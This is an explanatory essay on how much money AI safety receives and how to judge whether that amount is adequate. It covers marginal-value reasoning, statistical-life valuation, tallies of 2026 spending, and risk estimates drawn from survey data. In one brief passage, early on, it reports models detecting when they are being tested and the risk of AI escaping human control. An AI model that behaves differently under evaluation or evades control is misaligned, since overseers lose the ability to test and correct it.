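# How Much to Spend on AI Safety, and How to Judge Whether Current Funding Is Enough

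## What it means for safety funding to be adequate

AI safety spending is money spent mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether it comes from the companies that build the systems, governments, or charitable foundations. Some economists think current spending is a small fraction of what it should be. Others doubt that the field could spend much more money well, or that anyone can calculate the right amount. People disagree partly because they use "enough" to mean several different things.

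### The harms, and what the money buys

The systems in question are mostly general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can do a wide variety of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts their risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is when a person uses a system to do harm, for instance to break into computers, run a fraud or work on a biological weapon. Malfunctions include ordinary accidents, where a system makes up facts or writes flawed code and somebody relies on it, and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from widespread use of the technology. Arguments about safety budgets mostly concern malicious use, accidents and loss of control.

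Existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, is the most extreme risk from both misuse and loss of control. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, but nobody has observed a catastrophe on the largest scale. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. The tone had changed somewhat by July 2026, when Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, described behaviour that undermines human control, such as a model's ability to detect when it is being tested, as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of more serious problems.

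Safety funding pays for researchers and the computing power for their experiments. Casper and Mindermann group the technical work into assessing risks, building more trustworthy systems, monitoring and correcting systems in use, and making society more resilient to failures. The last group includes work well outside computer science, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their agenda leaves out policy research, which a safety budget would normally include. Governments also run AI safety institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Japan and South Korea.

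It is hard to say exactly what counts as safety research. Casper and Mindermann define it as research that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, but a lot of work does both. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it less dangerous and also easier to sell. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, add that some safety measures may require advanced capabilities to carry out. Any total for safety spending therefore depends on how the person counting defines safety work.

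### Three questions that people run together

A claim that AI safety gets too little money could rest on how much the world spends now, how much would be worth spending, or whether the next dollar would help, given what earlier dollars have already bought. Measuring current spending is a matter of adding up budgets. Judging how much would be worth spending requires a view of how likely the harms are, what it is worth to avoid them, and how much of the danger money can remove. A tiny budget doesn't show that more money would help, since the field may have no good use for it, and even a field with an enormous budget may still be the best place for another million dollars.

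The most useful definition of adequacy concerns the next dollar, because that is what a donor or a finance ministry has to decide how to spend. Economists call this the marginal dollar, as opposed to the average dollar already in the budget. Funding is adequate at the level where the next dollar would do as much good in AI safety as in its best other use. A budget can therefore be too large as well as too small, which is easy to overlook when the question is whether funding is "adequate".

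The best alternative use of the money depends on who holds it. For a foundation it might be malaria prevention, and for a government it might be flood defences or a lower tax. Inside an AI company, the scarce resource may be chips rather than cash. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among safety research, paying customers and capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Every chip that goes to safety comes from one of the other two. A company could reasonably conclude that its safety budget is adequate, while everyone who bears the risk but earns none of the revenue concludes from the same facts that it is inadequate.

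### Why a large risk does not settle the budget

A hypothetical government has $10 million to add to one of two programmes. The earthquake programme deals with a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would kill 500,000 people, or 50,000 expected deaths (deaths multiplied by their probability). The water programme deals with a contaminant that will kill about 500 people.

| | Earthquake programme | Water programme |
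|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths that remain | 50,000 | 500 |
| Money spent so far | $100 million | $10 million |
| Expected deaths prevented so far | 10,000 | 50 |
| Average cost per death prevented | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected deaths that the next $10 million would prevent | 1 | 100 |
| Marginal cost per death prevented | $10 million | $100,000 |

The new money should go to water, even though the earthquake is a hundred times the larger threat and the money spent on it so far has done far more good per dollar. Engineers have already strengthened the buildings they know how to strengthen, so another $10 million would achieve almost nothing there until somebody has a better idea. The water programme has filters to install but no money to install them.

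The size of a risk matters because it determines how much it is worth to remove a given share of it. With the next $10 million, the earthquake programme would have to remove only 0.2% of the remaining danger it addresses to match the water programme removing 20% of its own. A programme that removes only a small share of a very large risk can therefore be the best use of money. But judging this also requires an estimate of the share that extra money would remove, which is usually harder to get than the size of the risk. It also helps to compare realistic amounts of money. If a testing laboratory costs $50 million to set up, a single dollar towards it does nothing, so the fair comparison is between spending $50 million there and spending it elsewhere.

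Some people argue directly from the size of the risk to the size of the budget. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) (p(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) compares a future with risky AI to one in which a good outcome is certain but society gives up a share of its consumption every year forever. It finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year for that certainty, even if the risk were only 1%, which the paper places at the very bottom of expert opinion. It compares this with an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and concludes that underinvestment is "colossal".

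The comparison cannot establish this, though it may well be true. The 10% figure comes from a model that assumes the payment removes the whole risk. If the same payment removed only a hundredth of the risk, the planner would pay far less, and if it removed none, the planner would pay nothing. The two percentages also measure different things, since one is a share of publications and the other a share of consumption. The Stanford economist Charles Jones did vary the effect of spending, in 10 million simulations. Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was negligible or the efforts did not work, although Jones concludes that the right amount is far above current spending.

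AI-generated sexual abuse imagery is a more concrete example. Casper and Mindermann consider the science comparatively mature and think the obstacle is getting companies to agree on standards, adopt the known tools and build safeguards that users cannot remove. Although the harm is severe and growing, more money for basic research on detection might do little to reduce it, while money for adoption might help a good deal.

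### Putting lives and dollars on one scale

Comparing a safety programme with other uses of money requires putting a value on reducing the risk of death. Governments do this with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the standard example, in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000.

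- 100,000 people × 1/100,000 = 1 expected death prevented
- 100,000 people × $100 = $10 million

Together they value preventing one expected death at $10 million. None of them has put a price on their own life, and the EPA warns against interpreting the figure as what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

Some economists estimate figures like the $100 by asking people directly, and others by observing what people do. In an example of the second approach, the economist Kip Viscusi told Marketplace (2019) that workers earn about $1,000 a year more for a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, so 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. Estimates vary by study and year. EPA uses a default of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize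 “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* acknowledges that the practice has many critics.

The figure sets a very low bar for AI safety spending. In a country of 300 million people, a $10 million grant breaks even if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 1 in 300 million, because that prevents one expected death. People who want much larger budgets use this kind of arithmetic, with some reason. But nobody can measure changes this small, so nobody can distinguish a grant whose benefits are thirty times its cost from one that achieves nothing. Even a grant whose benefits exceed its cost may not be the best use of the money. In the example above, the earthquake programme's next $10 million just breaks even at this value, while the same amount spent on the water programme does a hundred times as much good.

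The figure also fits AI catastrophe rather poorly. EPA applies it to regulations that typically cut a person's yearly risk by at most 1 in 1,000. Many estimates of catastrophic AI risk are larger, and simple multiplication then gives odd results. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this is more than a year's economic output per head in the United States. In its guidelines for economic analyses, EPA (2024) grants that the ideal value would come from the people affected and the type of risk they face, but that analysts lack the time and money to find it and so borrow existing estimates. Those estimates come from dangerous jobs, whose risks are very different from human extinction. People seem to pay extra to avoid cancer, perhaps out of dread, and often pay more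 when a measure protects others as well as themselves, so the borrowed number could be too low for AI. It also gives no weight to people who are not yet born.

### Why no market price shows the right level

Nobody has to work out how much a town should spend on bread, because if there are too few bakeries, the price of bread rises and someone opens another. Prices don't correct a shortage of AI safety research in the same way, in part because much of what the research produces is a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and its producer cannot exclude anyone. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are the usual examples. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the inputs to safety research, such as chips and engineers, are ordinary scarce goods, while the knowledge it produces is largely public. A company that pays for a better way to detect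 dangerous behaviour in its models bears the whole cost, but its competitors can learn the method by reading the paper. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay, which economists call free-riding, and total spending ends up lower than all of them would like.

This tendency has exceptions. Blomquist and colleagues observe that a state with enough at stake may pay for a public good alone, whatever other states do. They also note that some safety techniques improve capabilities, so competing governments or companies may prefer to keep them secret.

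A separate problem is that the harm from an accident falls mostly on people other than those who decide, which makes it an externality. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* uses the example of a noisy bakery. Customers may all prefer a quiet town, but a single loaf makes no noticeable difference to the noise, so they buy the cheaper one, and the baker who paid for soundproofing loses trade. A few neighbours could bargain with the baker, but an AI catastrophe would harm billions of people, most of whom have no dealings with the company concerned. Competition can make this worse. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), once there are enough firms, they race for human-level AI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

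Markets still supply some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of what it spends. Casper and Mindermann find that doubts about the reliability of AI agents are holding back their adoption, which gives developers a commercial reason to make agents more reliable. Customers will pay for safety they notice in a product, but they have much less reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that would hit everyone, whichever product they bought.

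No market price determines how much safety funding is adequate, so someone has to judge it in steps. The first steps are to count what is spent now, estimate a risk that nobody has yet observed, and convert that risk into a sum of money. The next are to estimate how much of the risk extra money would remove and to find out whether the field lacks money or whether people, computing power or ideas are scarcer. The last are to compare the result with spending in other fields and decide how much of the cost AI companies should pay.

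## Counting what is spent now

The world is probably spending between $1 billion and $4 billion on AI safety in 2026. The range is wide mainly because AI companies, which may well be the largest spenders, do not publish their safety budgets. Figures for donors are easier to find, but several are pledges or guesses.

Assigning each dollar to whoever pays it prevents double counting, since a foundation's grant to a university then appears only under the foundation. Recording the dollar in the year it is spent also helps, because that may be long after it was promised. Most counts lack the data to do both.

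### Donors

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts total AI safety spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Spending then roughly doubled each year, to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The author forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called this a very loose guess.

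These totals cover organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, plus a rough allowance of $300,000 for each safety researcher at an AI company. Several researchers had just left non-profits for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AI Impacts points out that such a move could raise a researcher's measured cost about tenfold without a matching change in their output.

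In 2024, grants for AI safety totaled about $111 million, which implies average growth of 40% a year since the 2017 forecast. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $63.6 million of this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn of Skype, gave $13.2 million. The US National Science Foundation gave $10 million, and OpenAI gave nearly as much to outside researchers.

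A public list of funders from the summer of 2026 has much larger sums. Many of the entries are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
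| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | no figure |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no figure |
| **Total** | **554** | **1,780** |

The 2025 total depends heavily on Coefficient's $400 million, which is the sum of the public grants from two of its funds. One is for AI, and the other covers global catastrophic risks more generally, so some of its grants may have little to do with AI. But the $400 million also excludes grants that Coefficient does not publish. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) gives Coefficient's total giving to all causes in 2025 as over $1 billion.

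Coefficient's expected $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 is hard to reconcile with its other commitments. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organisation is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all causes. In July it raised its 2026 allocation for the cost-effective global health charities that GiveWell recommends to $1 billion. If both figures are right, spending $1 billion on AI safety would leave nothing for farm animal welfare or its other causes. The total could exceed $2 billion, since Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith in late August that it had already spent more than twice as much as last year. Even so, $1 billion for AI safety looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

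The next two entries are also uncertain. Longview directs most of its money by recommending grants to wealthy donors. The running total on its website rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the year, but large gifts arrive unevenly, so the first half of the year may be a poor guide to the second. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on its $130 million of grants so far and its plan to give $1 billion across all causes.

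Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation make up 90% of the 2026 total, so a cautious count should hold Coefficient at its 2025 level, include only what Longview had directed by June, and leave out the OpenAI Foundation. That comes to $577 million. The other funders add $180 million, for a total of about $760 million. Donors' spending in 2026 is therefore probably between $760 million and $1.78 billion.

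Either figure is a big increase on 2024, but the apparent fivefold jump from 2024 to 2025 is partly due to how grants are counted. Coefficient's giving to all causes rose by a little over 50% in 2025, while its recorded giving to AI safety rose more than sixfold. Some of that increase is real. Smith reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, more than half of what the foundation gave to AI safety in 2024. But the two counts include different categories of grants, and if a grant that large funds several years of work, counting all of it in 2025 overstates what the field spent that year.

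### Governments and universities

The UK has the largest government programme. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, and by 2025 the institute had around £66 million a year. It tests advanced models before and after release and funds outside research. One of its grant programmes, the Alignment Project, started in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

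Other countries spend far less than the UK. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started in 2024 with up to $10 million from Congress. Canada committed C$50 million to its institute over five years, or about US$7 million a year. With the UK's spending, the total is a little over $100 million a year.

The European Union's AI Office is harder to classify. Its staff enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, some of which concern severe risks, and check the safety work of AI companies. But the office also promotes the use of AI in European industry, so only part of its budget should count as safety spending. Including that part, the institutes in Japan and South Korea, and research grants, a reasonable range for all governments is $100 million to $200 million, though the upper end is a guess.

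Universities do a good deal of safety research, but mostly with outside funding, so adding their budgets to those of foundations and research councils would count many dollars twice. For example, the National Science Foundation's safety programme announced $20 million for 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. A grant from this programme to a professor could be counted as university, government and foundation spending.

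A larger uncertainty is how much ordinary computer science to include. Many academics work on making software transparent or reliable without thinking about catastrophe, and their results may still prove useful. Even after a heavy discount for indirect relevance, one rough calculation puts the value of this work to AI safety at about the same as that of everything funded by donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good and has links to many of the field's donors. AI Impacts left such work out because its relevance is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to find. The definition of safety spending as money *mainly* meant to prevent severe harm also excludes it. That rule is sensible for a budget, but it means the field gets more help than its budget suggests.

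### Inside the AI companies

The simplest way to estimate a company's safety spending from the outside is to count its safety researchers, multiply by an average salary and double the result to cover offices, benefits and equipment. This method gave a combined estimate of about $32 million a year in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture.

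That estimate is now out of date, and its method probably gave too low a figure from the start. The doubling of wages was based on the accounts of small non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. A company that trains the largest models can give its safety team far more computing power than any non-profit could afford, so salaries may be a small part of the team's cost.

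In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some figures of its own. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers disclose how they divide their computing power. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

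News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures, so the 6% is the safer number to use. Soni reports the 12% as the share of AI-conducted research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of research computing power used by AI-driven work of any kind. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6% to 12% depending on the type of research, which fits Soni's account.

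Anthropic has not disclosed the figure needed to convert 6% into dollars. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, or $17.9 billion annualized. That total covers both research and running Claude for customers, and the table shows how much the dollar figure depends on the split between them.

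| Assumed share of computing costs that goes to research | Research computing per year | Safety computing per year, at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4.5 billion | $270 million |
| 50% | $9.0 billion | $540 million |
| 75% | $13.4 billion | $810 million |

The middle row covers only one company's computing power, but it is about as large as all the donations in the 2025 list combined. The calculation leaves out salaries and assumes that one week in July was typical, which nobody outside the company can check. Anthropic's draft prospectus might have given a better figure, but according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, it did not disclose spending on safety research.

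Applying the same percentage to OpenAI or Google would be little more than guesswork. Companies organise the work differently, and a company that counts security staff, customer-abuse teams and content filters as safety spending will report a higher number than one that counts only research.

### Pledges and double counting

Counting pledges as spending causes the largest errors, because pledges are much larger than the grants that follow. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to charitable work in October 2025. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* notes that the foundation gave no time frame. In March 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion over the following year for health, life sciences, and the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health. It granted $7.6 million in 2024.

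Counting the full $25 billion as safety funding therefore gets both the timing and the purpose wrong. Even the foundation's "AI resilience" programme is broader than AI safety, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Some of its biosecurity work may well belong in the total, but work on screen use by teenagers probably does not.

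Money that a charity has already received can be just as misleading a guide to current spending. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, received a cryptocurrency gift worth about $600 million on paper. One forecast of safety funding for 2024 assumed that the institute could sell it for $300 million and give away $30 million a year for ten years. The institute's grants for AI safety in 2024 came to about $5 million.

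Double counting usually happens when one fund gives to another. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers, granted $6.67 million in 2023, about two thirds of it for AI safety. It received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year, so adding both funders' outgoing grants would count part of Open Philanthropy's money twice. The 2026 list has similar overlaps, since Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. These overlaps involve small funders and barely affect the total.

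Double counting could grow as the large funders begin to handle each other's money. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, that over $200 million of Coefficient's 2025 giving came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. If those donors also publish their own totals, or a donor adviser such as Longview includes the same gifts in its figures, the overlap could be much larger than a few million dollars. Government programmes can also overlap with private ones. The UK's Alignment Project's partners include Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, so their contributions could easily be counted both in the project's total and in their own.

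An AI company's charitable fund is not necessarily a safety fund. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a public benefit fund with 5% of its shares. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the holding as 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. That is around forty times the highest estimate of what donors will give to AI safety in 2026, so if the fund were included, it would be much larger than every other entry.

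There is little reason to count Anthropic's new public benefit fund as current spending on AI safety. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, list its possible uses as including donations to non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic's safety research will continue inside the company, while the fund allows other kinds of giving. The fund could still decide to support outside safety groups, and those grants should then be counted in the years they are paid.

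Smaller funders also have mixed purposes. Macroscopic Ventures gave around $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Its work to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI and conflict between AI systems clearly counts as safety. It also works on AI welfare, meaning the interests that AI systems themselves might have, which may be worthwhile but is a different cause. Most AI grants from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, are for speeding up science or making AI more useful, and only its programme on the science of AI safety belongs in the table.

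### Research that also raises capability

Spending is hardest to classify when it funds work that improves both safety and capability. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people prefer. Tallies of safety work often include it as a contribution by OpenAI, but it also helped turn models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

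In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tried to measure the overlap between safety and general capability. They scored dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely those scores correlated with results on safety tests. On several popular safety tests, including some of truthfulness and ethics, more capable models generally did better. A developer could therefore report progress in safety when it had only built a more capable model. Other safety tests showed little connection with capability, and on some measures of dangerous knowledge more capable models did worse. The paper recommends that safety researchers concentrate on properties that don't improve simply because models become more capable.

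This gives anyone counting safety spending a reason to be suspicious of budgets that pay for higher scores on the first kind of test. The work may still have value, because a correlation across many models doesn't show what a particular project achieved, and a gain in truthfulness is real even if the model also became more capable. For a budget, the useful question is whether the company would have paid for the work anyway. If customers want a more reliable coding assistant, the cost of making it reliable is mostly a cost of doing business, even when the work also prevents accidents. Outsiders can rarely answer this question, because the answer depends on what the company would have done without a safety budget.

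Soni reports that Anthropic counted work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally, which makes the 6% safety share conservative. If another 6% of the company's research computing power went to such mixed work, splitting it evenly would raise the safety share to 9%, and counting all of it as safety would raise the share to 12%, with no change in the research itself. A company that wanted to look generous could count all mixed work as safety.

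Some people in the field would go further and subtract spending on interpretability, which is research on how models work internally. They argue that it makes AI easier to steer and therefore more useful, which speeds up development before anyone knows how to make very powerful systems safe. Others regard the same research as one of the best hopes of detecting a dangerous model. Two people could therefore agree on every dollar spent and still disagree about how much of the money buys safety.

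### Why critics' totals are larger

Critics of the field usually count over a longer period and include more organisations. Fortune (2025) reports a tally by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who found that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The donors she counted include Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted after his exchange FTX collapsed. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, used her work to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

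Weiss-Blatt's total is quite plausible. Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety by around the end of 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $53 million. Bankman-Fried's foundation had donated about $32 million before it closed. Adding $111 million for 2024 and $554 million for 2025 gives nearly $1.1 billion. The total is therefore consistent with an annual figure of around half a billion dollars, but a reader who mistakes it for a yearly budget will think the field had twice as much money as it did.

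Her map also covers groups that campaign for strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI. Money spent on such a campaign counts as safety spending if the aim is to prevent severe harm, even if the proposals would do more harm than good or the campaign failed to change public opinion.

A far larger figure comes from a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the *New York Post* used the report to claim that a network centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy calls the newspaper's account deceptive. These figures are a poor measure of AI safety spending, since most of the $5.9 billion seems to have gone to other causes. The report attributes only about $611 million to political candidates, political groups with undisclosed donors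 and AI safety organisations combined. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in its whole history, according to Smith, and is a major funder of global health and animal welfare.

### A range for 2026

With pledges and obvious overlaps removed, the estimates for 2026 look like this.

| Payer | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 760 | 1,780 | Plans and extrapolations for the three largest funders |
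| Governments | 100 | 200 | How much regulation and university research to include |
| AI companies | 270 | 2,400 | Almost no disclosure |
| **Total** | **1,130** | **4,380** | |

The low figure for companies counts only Anthropic's computing power and assumes that a quarter of its computing costs go to research. The high figure assumes three quarters, and that two other companies each spend as much as Anthropic. The true total could be above this range because neither figure includes salaries. It could also be below the range if Anthropic's week in July was unusual, or if much of the money labelled safety pays for work the companies would have done anyway.

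Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what society devotes to the problem needs the full range. A donor considering funding independent researchers may care more about the first two rows, which total $0.9 billion to $2 billion, because money inside a company is not available to anyone else.

### The money that may come next

Donors could soon have much more to give. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners spent 10% of this each year, they would spend roughly $40 billion annually, or four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation. That sum would cover all causes, not just AI safety, and Berger put it at less than 10% of total US philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is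 waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that the projection comes from a model and that nobody has committed the money.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and investors have a right to receive. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

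Anthropic's new wealth will also take time to reach charities. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, or until about May 2027, and that the founders and other large holders must wait up to a year. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but Mint notes that the pledges are not binding.

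Nobody knows how much of this would go to AI safety. If the full $40 billion a year arrived, a 5% share would be $2 billion, more than the highest estimate of what all donors will give to the field in 2026. A 1% share would be $400 million, about what Coefficient alone gave in 2025.

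## Estimating a risk that has not yet been observed

Whether $1 billion to $4 billion a year is a lot or a little depends partly on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash by counting crashes, but there are no AI catastrophes to count. Any estimate has to come from the absence of disasters so far, people's judgement, a model of how a disaster could happen, or smaller incidents.

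### What a clean record shows

Suppose the world has had ten years of powerful AI without a catastrophe, and that the chance of one is the same every year. If the yearly risk is p, the probability of ten clean years in a row is (1 − p)^10. With a yearly risk of 5%, that probability is 60%, so the record is hardly evidence against such a risk. With a yearly risk of 50%, it is about one in a thousand. Statisticians usually look for the risk at which the clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

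- (1 − p)^10 = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Yearly risks above 26% are therefore hard to reconcile with the record, but any risk from zero to 26% is consistent with it. A shortcut called the rule of three divides three by the number of years without the event, which gives 30%. The shortcut is more accurate for longer records.

The 26% is an upper bound and shouldn't be used as a best guess. Laplace's rule gives a best guess by adding one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which makes 1/12, or about 8% a year. The rule assumes that before the record began, every yearly risk from 0% to 100% was equally plausible. That is an odd assumption for a global catastrophe, and ten years of data are too few to correct it. The same rule implies a 48% chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years. If the count starts in 1956, when the field held its founding workshop, the rule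 gives 1/72, or 1.4% a year, from the same absence of catastrophes.

All these calculations assume that the risk is the same every year, but each year's AI systems are more powerful than the last. Suppose instead that the underlying rate of catastrophe doubled every year. The early years would then have been almost safe even if the risk is high now. Ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the same 95% level, with a risk of up to 78% in the tenth year and 95% in the eleventh, so they would put practically no limit on next year's risk. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about deaths that AI has already caused in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. There are too few deaths to establish a trend. A trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology, not the systems that people worry about.

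Survivorship bias also affects estimates of extinction risk. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so any record we can consult shows none, however high the risk was. Imagine 1,000 dangerous planets with a 10% yearly risk of extinction and 1,000 safe planets with a 0.1% risk. After ten years, about 350 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safe ones still have inhabitants, and all of those inhabitants see a record without extinctions. Some argue that the record therefore contains no evidence about extinction risk. Others argue that survival is still some evidence of safety, because a survivor is almost three times as likely to live on a safe planet. The dispute matters less for smaller catastrophes, since one that killed a tenth of humanity would leave the rest to record it.

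### Asking AI researchers

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About half of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

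This is illogical, because a catastrophe with one specific cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording alone doubled the median. Grace and colleagues also found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

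AI Impacts published a newer round of the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median on the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

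The newer survey went to 19,874 email addresses, and about one in ten people replied. Nobody knows how the rest would have answered, but if their average answer had been 2%, the mean for the whole group would be below 4%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics have misunderstood the survey's methods and underrated them. But Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey warn against treating the sample as representative of the industry. They think it contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names.

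The answers on timing are another reason for caution. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports an even wider gap in the 2023 round, of more than 69 years. People whose answers move by half a century when the question changes slightly may not have a firm view on extinction either.

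The general question also has no end date, which makes the answer hard to use in a budget. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% spread evenly to 2100 is about 0.14% a year. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, said on X that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%, as reported in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is a much more alarming claim than the median researcher's 10%, which has no end date.

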